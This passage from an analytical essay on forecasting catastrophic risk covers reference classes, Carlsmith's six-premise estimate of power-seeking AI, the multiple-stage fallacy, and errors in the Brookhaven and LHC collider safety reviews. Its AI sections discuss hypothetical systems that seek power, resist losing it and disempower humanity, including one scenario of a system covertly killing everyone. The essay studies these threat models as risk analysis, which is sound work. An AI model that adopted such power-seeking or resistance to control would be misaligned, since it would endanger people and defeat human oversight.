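The third row counts only the years since the Cold War ended, and its result is perverse. Many people think the world became safer then, but the estimate rises because there are fewer peaceful years to count. Laplace's rule gives the same estimate for any two peaceful periods of equal length, even if one was much more dangerous.

The last row covers a slightly different event, any use of nuclear weapons in war. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki means that one year out of 81 had an attack, so the rule gives 2/83. Starting the count in the year of that attack also raises the estimate.

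People who add their own judgement give lower estimates for a narrower event. Luisa Rodríguez, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, combined several kinds of estimate and put the annual chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1%, but of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters, thought even 0.38% was too high for the years since the Cold War, because methods of de-escalation had improved and people had learned from past close calls. The estimate in the third row of the table starts from the same period but moves in the opposite direction.

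### The rival classes for AI

For nuclear war, the classes in the table disagree by a factor of less than four about the coming year. The classes that people propose for advanced AI disagree far more:

| Reference class | What it shares with advanced AI | An important difference | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed doomsday predictions | People warn that the end is near | Many of the predictions had no evidence behind them | Extinction is very unlikely |
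| Past technologies | People build, sell and regulate them | None could make plans of its own | Accidents happen and people adapt |
| Decades of AI hype | The same field made similar promises | AI systems now do many things that earlier ones could not | Dangerous systems are far off |
| Species displaced by more capable ones | A less capable group meets a more capable one | Nobody designed the more capable species | Extinction is a serious danger |

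The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who think about the distant future should take the outside view, which means looking for a class of similar cases instead of picturing what might happen. According to *Inside/outside view*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. The experiments behind the outside view concerned more ordinary predictions. In one, students who pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Other students expected to finish four days before, and both groups finished three days before. Last year's shopping is a good guide to this year's, but nobody has shown that the industrial revolution is as good a guide to AI.

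No past technology has wiped out humanity, which is reassuring, but the risk we infer for the next one depends on how many technologies we count. Laplace's rule gives it about a 1% chance of wiping us out if we count a hundred, and about 0.1% if we count a thousand. Someone who treats electricity as one technology will therefore get a higher estimate than someone who counts the motor, the telegraph and the light bulb separately. This reference class is more useful for predicting how people respond to danger, since companies and governments have often made machines safer after accidents. As section 1 explained, that helps only if the first accidents are survivable.

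In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer mocks people who are waiting for the "AI rapture", which groups them with both the hype merchants and the failed prophets. Past hype is a reason to doubt the first of the four claims in section 2, that someone will build AI systems capable of overpowering humanity, but it's no reason to think such systems would be safe. Past hype also becomes less relevant as AI systems learn to do the tasks that earlier ones couldn't.

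The concerned side's favorite reference class is displaced species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction, and no other human species survives today. But one species caused all these cases, so they are closer to one observation than to many. Chimpanzees and crows have so far survived alongside us, though human activity has greatly raised other species' extinction rate. Humans are also harder to wipe out than most animals. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across the wide range of environments where people live. The biggest difference is that natural selection made our ancestors compete for food and territory, whereas companies choose how to train an AI system, even if they do not fully control the result. The comparison therefore depends on the second claim, that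 some AI systems will pursue aims that conflict with human survival or freedom.

### Testing the argument from failed predictions

A popular argument from failed predictions is that people have often announced the end of the world, it has never ended, and so we should not believe the latest announcement.

The blogger Scott Alexander objects to arguing from one mistaken fear, for example about overpopulation or coffee, that fears about AI are mistaken too. One fear that came to nothing proves very little, because everybody already knew that such fears exist. People have also taken plenty of dangers too lightly, including tobacco and lead in petrol. To use the failed predictions as a base rate, the sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks that hardly anyone has tried. Even a fear drawn at random from history would be weak evidence,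 and one that somebody picked because it came to nothing is almost no evidence.

Alexander admits that his own side does something similar. People who worry about AI like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but some things, such as perpetual motion, really are impossible.

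A sceptic can improve the argument by narrowing the class to predictions of human *extinction*. This excludes tobacco, and every remaining prediction whose date has passed was false. But no one could have observed a different record, because a correct prediction would have left no survivors.

The record of failed doomsday predictions still has some value as evidence, for the same reason that humanity's long survival is evidence about natural risks. But this holds only if the predictions were about real dangers. A preacher who calculates the date of the apocalypse from scripture doesn't expose humanity to any danger, so our survival past that date is not evidence about the risk from a new machine.

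The failed predictions are better evidence about the people who make them, so they are a good reason not to believe in a catastrophe just because somebody confidently predicts one. Anyone who fears AI only because famous people do should probably fear it less. Someone who has gone through the argument step by step has less reason to change their mind, because the failure of other arguments doesn't show which step of this one is wrong.

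### Whether any class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of the proposed reference classes supports a numerical estimate. They describe a spectrum that runs from coin tosses through car accidents to political events, with extinction by AI far beyond those. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents may all resemble some part of the problem, but in their view they provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

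Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, argues that even events that look unique can be compared with past ones. In 2015 many people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had done. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which have happened before. The evidence that this approach works comes from forecasting tournaments. *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019) explains that a single forecast of a one-off event can hardly be right or wrong, but over many such events some people forecast better than others, using techniques that others can learn. To study this, an American intelligence research agency sponsored four large tournaments on political events from 2011 to 2015.

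The tournaments are good evidence that uniqueness alone doesn't make forecasting hopeless. But their questions were about politics, where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works. (They have a separate complaint about scoring forecasts of very rare events.) Their case against putting a number on AI risk seems right to me, but they go too far in saying that the comparisons reveal "nothing". They allow elsewhere that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative insight. The history of engineering, for example, is relevant to how often people fix a fault before it kills anyone. And if no reference class fits AI, sceptics can't use the record of past technologies or failed prophecies to show that the risk is tiny.

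The phrase "outside view" is part of the trouble. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once urged people to use the outside view much more, but later proposed that they stop using the phrase. He had noticed people using it to describe extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. The experiments on base rates don't support the feeling that something is weird, but calling that feeling an "outside view" makes it sound as though they do.

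Kokotajlo advises people to name the method they are actually using. Yudkowsky expected them to carry on as before and call it "reference class forecasting", so he suggested a test. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the comparison is only an analogy. Using last year's Christmas shopping to predict this year's passes the test. All four AI classes in the table probably fail it, so the result should not be called a base rate, though that is no reason to ignore the classes.

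### Reporting the spread

A fair way to use reference classes is to list several, including at least one that the other side would choose, before working out what any of them implies. A fair argument also states what the members of each class share with the case and which part of the claim the class bears on. Sometimes a different question makes the comparison easier. Kahneman and Tversky observe that we can compare the percentages by which two unrelated development projects went over budget, even though their costs may be impossible to compare. Similarly, nobody can count past escapes by superintelligent machines, but someone could count how often the makers of a new technology discovered a serious fault only after selling it.

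It then helps to report the whole range. For nuclear war, the table above supports a statement like "between 0.8% and 2.8% for the next year, depending on when we start counting and what we assume beforehand". A reader who disagrees with one of the choices can see how much it matters.

For AI, the estimated chance of extinction ranges from about 1%, if we count a hundred past technologies, to nearly 100%, if we count the other human species that met ours. Averaging the two gives about 50%, but adding another class with a 1% rate would lower the average to 34% without any change in the danger. The estimates differ because comparing an advanced AI system to past technologies treats it as a tool, while comparing it to our species treats it as a rival. To choose between these comparisons, people have to argue about how such a system would behave.

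## Multiplying through a step-by-step argument

The risk of a disaster caused by advanced AI depends on several things that have not happened yet. To estimate it, a forecaster can split the disaster into successive steps that would all have to occur, give each step a probability, and multiply. If there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system, and a 10% chance that people lose control of it once it exists, the chance of both is 5%.

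Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. In symbols, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where the bar means "given". Suppose a disaster requires a company to build a dangerous system, release it and then fail to contain it. A forecaster thinks the company is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each step has a 10% chance if the company is careful and a 90% chance if it is careless. Taken separately, each step looks like 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%.

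But a company that has built a dangerous system is probably careless, which raises the chance that it releases the system to 82%. If it does release the system, it is almost certainly careless, so the chance that it fails to contain the system is 89%. The correct answer is 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36%, nearly three times the first answer.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applied this method to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considers systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans. Power helps with almost any aim, so a system with the wrong aims might try to gain it and to stop anyone from taking it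 away. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the people cleaning it up.

All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each is conditional on the ones above it. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Total if this premise were certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
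| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some released systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

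The product is about 5%. Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total. Raising the third or the fifth premise to certainty would bring the total to almost 13%, while raising the sixth would barely change it. Putting both the third and the fifth at 80% gives about 21%, and putting both at 10% gives 0.3%. The estimate for the first premise is the most out of date. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that many people would now put it well above 65%, but even certainty would only bring the total to 7.9%.

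So most of the argument is about premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But a system only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually encounters, and he thought training it strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the defeat of humanity. Yet a world that had let things get that bad might also fail to fix them.

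Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, without publishing new figures for the premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. That estimate has no deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it is hard to tell how much his view of the original argument has changed.

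He also warned readers to rely very little on the numbers. When he used high-end guesses for all six premises, he got about 40%. Small errors compound quickly when many probabilities are multiplied together. If he had overestimated the probability of every premise by a factor of one and a half, the right answer would be under 0.5%. If he had underestimated them all by the same factor, it would be 34%, with each probability capped at 100%.

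### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this method tends to give probabilities that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people underrate the later steps because imagining that the earlier ones have happened changes their minds much less than seeing them happen would. He also says they forget that the same outcome may come about in other ways, and that they are reluctant to assign probabilities near 100%, so a sceptic can push any result towards zero by listing more steps. Jeff Kaufman quotes this argument and replies to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

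Yudkowsky's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. Trump won it. Silver probably judged the last stages by what he thought of Trump at the start, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already survived the earlier ones.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, made the same criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects the multi-step format produced it.

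One test is to change the number of premises. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He admits he was used to thinking in six premises by then, so the match is weak evidence in his favour. Soares also tried both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

Another test is to ask people to estimate the probability of each step and also of the whole. The forecasting company Good Judgment did this with superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Multiplying their median answers for the six premises gives 0.2%, but their median for all six being true was 1%. In a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, carried out for the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the average answers for the steps also multiplied to less than the direct estimate,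 18.7% against 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

Every gap is in the direction Yudkowsky predicted, though the fallacy may not fully explain the gaps. The survey's direct question also covered disasters that skip one of the steps. Multiplying medians can also mislead even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps. One says 10% and 90%, another says 90% and 10%, and the last says 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

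Apart from the superforecasters' fivefold gap, these differences are fairly small. Judging by them, the format might explain why someone says 19% rather than 23%, but not why Carlsmith said 5% and Soares said 77%.

The charge of underrating later steps does seem to apply to premise 5. Soares argued that few systems would be powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage yet too weak to disempower humanity. He also doubted that a costly failure would make the world careful, since the coronavirus pandemic cost about ten trillion dollars and he did not expect it to end risky research on viruses. Carlsmith answered that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked a strong reaction. But he had some sympathy with Soares's first point, and said he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to link it more closely to premise 4. Raising the probability of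 premise 5 from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the total to just over 10%.

The charge of ignoring other routes is weaker against the report, which says that it covers only one kind of disaster. Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit every premise, for example if somebody builds such a system out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. The charge is stronger against people who quote 5% as the total risk from AI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a contest entry, estimated that if someone builds artificial general intelligence by 2070, there is a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it and another 6% from other disasters connected with it.

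Soares's more interesting objection is that Carlsmith treated catastrophe as requiring six conditions to hold, so that humanity survives if any one of them fails. He offered a reversed version. Perhaps humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, *and* researchers are competent and careful. Multiplying moderate-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Eli Lifland makes a similar point in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which argues that the steps should lead to a world where catastrophe has become very unlikely, because avoiding it so far doesn't remove the danger.

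Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive even if not all three conditions are met. A mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem, for instance. That seems right, and it means 22.5% is too low for the same reason Soares thinks 5% is too low. Both sides can use the format to make the outcome they doubt look improbable.

### When a vivid chain seems too likely

People can also make the opposite mistake and find a detailed story more believable than the odds of its steps justify. Soares describes a system that earns money anonymously online, hires people to make biological materials, designs microscopic machines, spreads them unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream, and kills everybody at once. Each step makes the next easier to picture. But a reader who gives each of the five steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole story only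 a 17% chance.

Soares offers this as one example of what such a system could do, so 17% would not be a fair estimate of the total risk. Still, a reader who came to expect extinction because of this one story would be too confident. The same effect may explain the higher survey estimates for loss of control in section 2.

Using fewer steps doesn't solve this problem, because a single premise in a short argument may contain unstated conditions. Carlsmith felt some of this doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and in his experience such visions of the future are generally wrong.

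*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a related problem with listing many routes to disaster. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is just under 10%. Someone who thinks each route has a 5% chance gets about 40%, or 50% if they add the probabilities. People rarely calculate the total. They say there are many ways for things to go wrong, and the listener supplies an inflated estimate.

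So people can't judge whether an argument is sound by counting its steps. Carlsmith gives the example of predicting that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction is true only if all three events happen, so anyone assessing it should multiply. To judge an argument about AI, people have to ask of each step whether the disaster could happen without it, and whether the earlier steps would make that step more likely.

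### Averaging uncertain steps

So far each step has had a single probability. If a forecaster is unsure what a step's probability is, the calculation produces a range of totals, and the forecaster has to choose how to summarise it.

Take three steps again. Each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, both equally likely, but this time learning about one tells you nothing about the others. There are eight equally likely combinations:

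| Steps with a 90% chance | Number of combinations | Chance of disaster in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean chance of disaster is 12.5%. The median is 4.5%, halfway between the fourth and fifth values, and in half of the combinations the risk is below 1%. The product is large only when every step is high, and the one combination where that happens accounts for nearly three quarters of the mean. The gap between the mean and the median grows as the possible values spread over more orders of magnitude.

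*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applied this reasoning to the survey of 42 people. It used a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, which takes the whole spread of possible values for each step and calculates the resulting spread of totals. The essay found that the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control system, once someone invents artificial general intelligence, is more likely than not below 3%, with a headline estimate of 1.6%.

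That figure is a geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A geometric mean multiplies the values together and takes a root, while an ordinary mean adds them and divides. A few high values therefore raise the geometric mean much less. For the eight combinations above, it comes to 3.2%, about a quarter of the ordinary mean.

Critics in the essay's comments objected that the geometric mean of the odds is the wrong average for a decision. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, and you think both are equally likely. Your overall chance is 25%, so if a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you gain $5 on average and should accept. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, and on that basis you would refuse. One critic put the ordinary mean of the essay's results at 9.65%, six times the headline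 figure.

The critics accepted that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool several people's forecasts of the same event. The essay's author defended using it on those grounds, since the data came from a survey, but was not very attached to it and cared more about the full range of results. The critics have the better case on which average to use, because once a person has settled on a range of possible risks, the probability to act on is the ordinary mean.

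The point about the range still holds. If most of the risk comes from a minority of very dangerous possibilities, it is worth finding out whether we are in one of them, and the essay recommends more research on whether AI systems will be easy to align. But the result depends on how the uncertainties are correlated. If the three steps in the table were either all at 10% or all at 90%, like the careful and careless companies, the mean would be 36% again.

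### How much weight several untested steps deserve

Kaufman defends multiplication by arguing that it works in business. An online shop estimates what share of visitors will look at a product, what share of those will put it in the basket and what share of those will pay. These estimates aren't perfect, but Kaufman says they do much better than guessing the final share directly. He adds that listing the steps protects people from overoptimistic plans. He had used the method to estimate the chance that freezing his body after death would lead to his revival, and he gave up the idea when the result fell below a threshold he had set in advance.

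But the shop can count its customers at every stage and correct its figures next month. Nobody can check a claim about whether the world would recover from a trillion-dollar AI failure that way. This is the main reason to distrust long arguments about AI, even if every step sounds plausible. The people who find the steps plausible are also an unusual group. Carlsmith says the friends and colleagues he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that he can't fully correct for this.

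An untested step may also need more support than it has. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for alarm needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different aims would all have reason to seek power. He argues that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. Power is often useful, but that doesn't mean a system would pursue it to the point of disempowering everyone.

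In Carlsmith's scheme, much of this doubt belongs in the third premise. A sceptic who puts that premise at 4% instead of 40% lowers the total to 0.5%. But lowering the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises for the same reason would largely count the doubt twice, because those premises already assume that tempting systems would seek power.

Those who give such arguments more weight can answer that everybody relies on untested steps. Someone who expects companies to notice dangerous behaviour, fix it in time and keep it fixed is also relying on a chain of claims about systems that don't exist yet. One commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to the commenter like a lot of confidence. But people are rightly more than 95% confident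 that most specific disasters won't happen, so the objection only works on someone who already finds this one fairly likely, as the commenter did.

In the 2023 follow-up study, the concerned again put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps than the sceptics did. Part of that difference is over how likely the whole argument is to rest on a mistake, which the next section covers.

The separate steps may be worth more than their product. Here are the figures behind three of the totals:

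| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Systems are feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

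Despite their lower total, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which include whether such systems will exist and be hard to make safe. Together these premises come to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. Almost all of their scepticism is about what happens after that. They thought it unlikely that the systems would do enormous damage, and very unlikely that such damage would end in humanity's defeat. They also doubted that a permanent loss of power would count as an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. Evidence about how well people contain a serious AI failure would do more to bring the two sides together than better forecasts of AI progress, which would help little.

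## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Carlsmith's six premises give 5%, but only if they are the right premises and he has understood how they fit together. Every calculated risk similarly depends on the argument behind it being sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed that this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. That is the chance of destruction if their argument is sound. Among a billion arguments that looked equally careful, many would contain a serious mistake, so the chance that theirs does is probably far greater than one in a billion.

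The correction follows from the ordinary rules of probability:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, the figure in the physicists' report. P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not-A) is the chance that it isn't, so the two add up to 100%. P(X | not-A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. The sum, P(X), is the chance of catastrophe once we allow for the argument being unsound.

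In the paper's example, the reported risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion, or arguing that the catastrophe is impossible, would hardly change the total, because either would reduce only the first of these chances.

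For larger risks the correction is trivial. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would change it to 9.99%.

### How often careful people make mistakes

Nobody has measured how often risk assessments are wrong, so Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the figure would be between 100 and 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even that would leave out the many flawed papers that never get retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Even in hospitals, where lives depend on the right dose, staff get it wrong roughly 1% to 2% of the time when they give a drug.

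An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, so P(A) is the chance that all three are good enough for the purpose. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

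Calculation errors can be elementary. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) describes NASA's safety estimates for Cassini, a spacecraft that flew past the Earth in August 1999 carrying plutonium. NASA put the chance that a software error would send it off course at 3 in a trillion. Weeks after Cassini passed safely, NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

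These examples make it hard to believe that any long argument has less than a one in a million chance of error, though medical papers may be less reliable than physics papers. But most errors are harmless. A rounding mistake, for example, rarely reverses a conclusion. If "unsound" covers every slip, P(not-A) is large, but P(X | not-A) should be very small, since few slips conceal a disaster. It would be wrong to take the error rate from a count of all mistakes and then assume that each mistake is dangerous.

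### The strangelet dispute at Brookhaven

The best-documented case is the particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, and physicists had speculated that matter also containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A small lump of it is called a strangelet. If a collision produced a long-lived strangelet with a negative charge, it would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, grow and attract another. In the worst case, this would continue until the Earth had become a dense ball perhaps a hundred metres across.

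Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to examine the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) listed four conditions that a disaster would require: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, the collider can make such lumps, and the lumps are negatively charged. Experts considered each condition unlikely, and the reviewers concluded that theory alone was enough to rule out a disaster.

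The review also cited the Moon's survival as evidence. The Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that include iron nuclei. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred there, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned at Brookhaven. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

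But the two situations differ. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so a strangelet would fly off at high speed and might break up before it could do any damage. Busza and colleagues therefore had to assume something about the strangelets' speeds. They also had to decide whether iron was a fair substitute for gold, whose nucleus is more than three times as heavy, and whether to count collisions at lower energies, where they thought strangelets were more likely to form. The limits on the risk over the collider's planned ten years depend heavily on these choices:

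| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent to the collider's | Highest risk allowed, 1999 version | Highest risk allowed, 2000 revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, collider energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Gold on iron, collider energy | No limit | No limit |

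Busza and colleagues considered the first row the most realistic, but the 1999 version also described the second and third rows as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The physicist Adrian Kent converted the results into the probabilities shown here. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he wrote that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth.

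Kent's guess is that the mistake came from treating evidence against near-certain disaster as overwhelming evidence of safety. If the collider were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then under the second row's assumptions about ten thousand of them should have formed on the Moon and survived. The chance of the Moon escaping would be e^(−10,000), or practically zero, so its survival rules out a risk that high. But if the collider's risk were 1 in 10,000, we should expect about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, and the chance of there being none would be e^(−1), or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore poor evidence against a risk of that size.

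Another group of physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, made the worst-case assumption that every strangelet produced on the Moon breaks up. They looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. Astronomers see few such explosions, which limited the collider's risk to 1 in 50 million over ten years. The group added that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow, because a yearly risk of 1 in 500 million would probably destroy the Earth at some point in that time. (He also multiplied the ten-year limit by the world's six billion people to get 120 expected deaths, which raises the separate question of how low a risk has to be.)

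Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that the argument from exploding stars requires strangelets to last until a star forms. Strangelets that lasted more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years could destroy the Earth, yet nearly all those made in space would decay before they reached a star. The lunar argument doesn't have this problem, but it relies on assumptions about speed and iron.

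After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring descriptions of their limits on the risk and admitted that, under worst-case assumptions, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They still considered the theoretical arguments compelling. According to Kent, the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in April 2003.

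None of this shows that the collider was dangerous. The figures are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. The critics made mistakes too. Kent's published paper gave the weakest limit as twice its correct value, and Johnson repeated the wrong figure before he tried to reproduce it and failed. Kent corrected it in 2015.

According to Ord and colleagues, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in 2005 that the earlier work had ignored survivor bias, and they corrected for it using the Earth's late formation. But Kent disputed even this correction in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, arguing that we can learn nothing from the date on Tegmark and Bostrom's own assumptions. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive long enough to produce observers as one that formed early. This is a serious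 objection to the argument as section 1 presented it.

### The case for the Large Hadron Collider

When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was preparing to start its more powerful Large Hadron Collider in 2008, its physicists could replace some of these assumptions with data. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reported that Brookhaven had collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei. The same simple model described the results for copper and gold, which made iron a more credible substitute. The particles' speeds were also spread at least as widely as the lunar argument had assumed.

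The same data strengthened the theoretical case. Particles came out of the collisions in the proportions expected at a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet should fall apart at some tens of billions of degrees, so Ellis and colleagues compared making one to making an ice cube in a furnace. Strangelets also need a high density of protons and neutrons, and the data confirmed that this density falls as the collision energy rises. The new collider's higher energy should therefore make it even less likely than Brookhaven's to produce strangelets.

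This was a real improvement, although the argument from exploding stars still assumed that strangelets would last long enough to reach a star. Direct searches for strangelets are of limited help. The STAR Collaboration, in *Strangelet Search in AuAu Collisions at 200 GeV*, searched 61 million of the most nearly head-on collisions at Brookhaven, and could at best show that no more than about one in ten million such collisions produced the heavier strangelets. At that rate, the planned ten-year programme could still have made hundreds of them.

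### How a court could judge a safety report

Suppose someone asks a judge to stop an experiment, and the laboratory produces a report that puts the risk close to zero. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, argues that the judge can't rely on that number, because the chance of a mistake in the report is much larger than the risk it reports. A second opinion may not help either, since qualified people usually work on the experiment or know those who do. CERN's 2008 review had five authors, and four of them worked at CERN. The calculation may also depend on facts that the experiment is supposed to discover, such as whether space has extra dimensions.

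Johnson's main example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could do so. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider could, under certain assumptions. CERN then argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. When a leading theorist questioned that, CERN commissioned a new argument based on observations of stars. Johnson sees a pattern of confident conclusions followed by new justifications. But people also replace their arguments when they honestly correct mistakes, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether CERN was biased.

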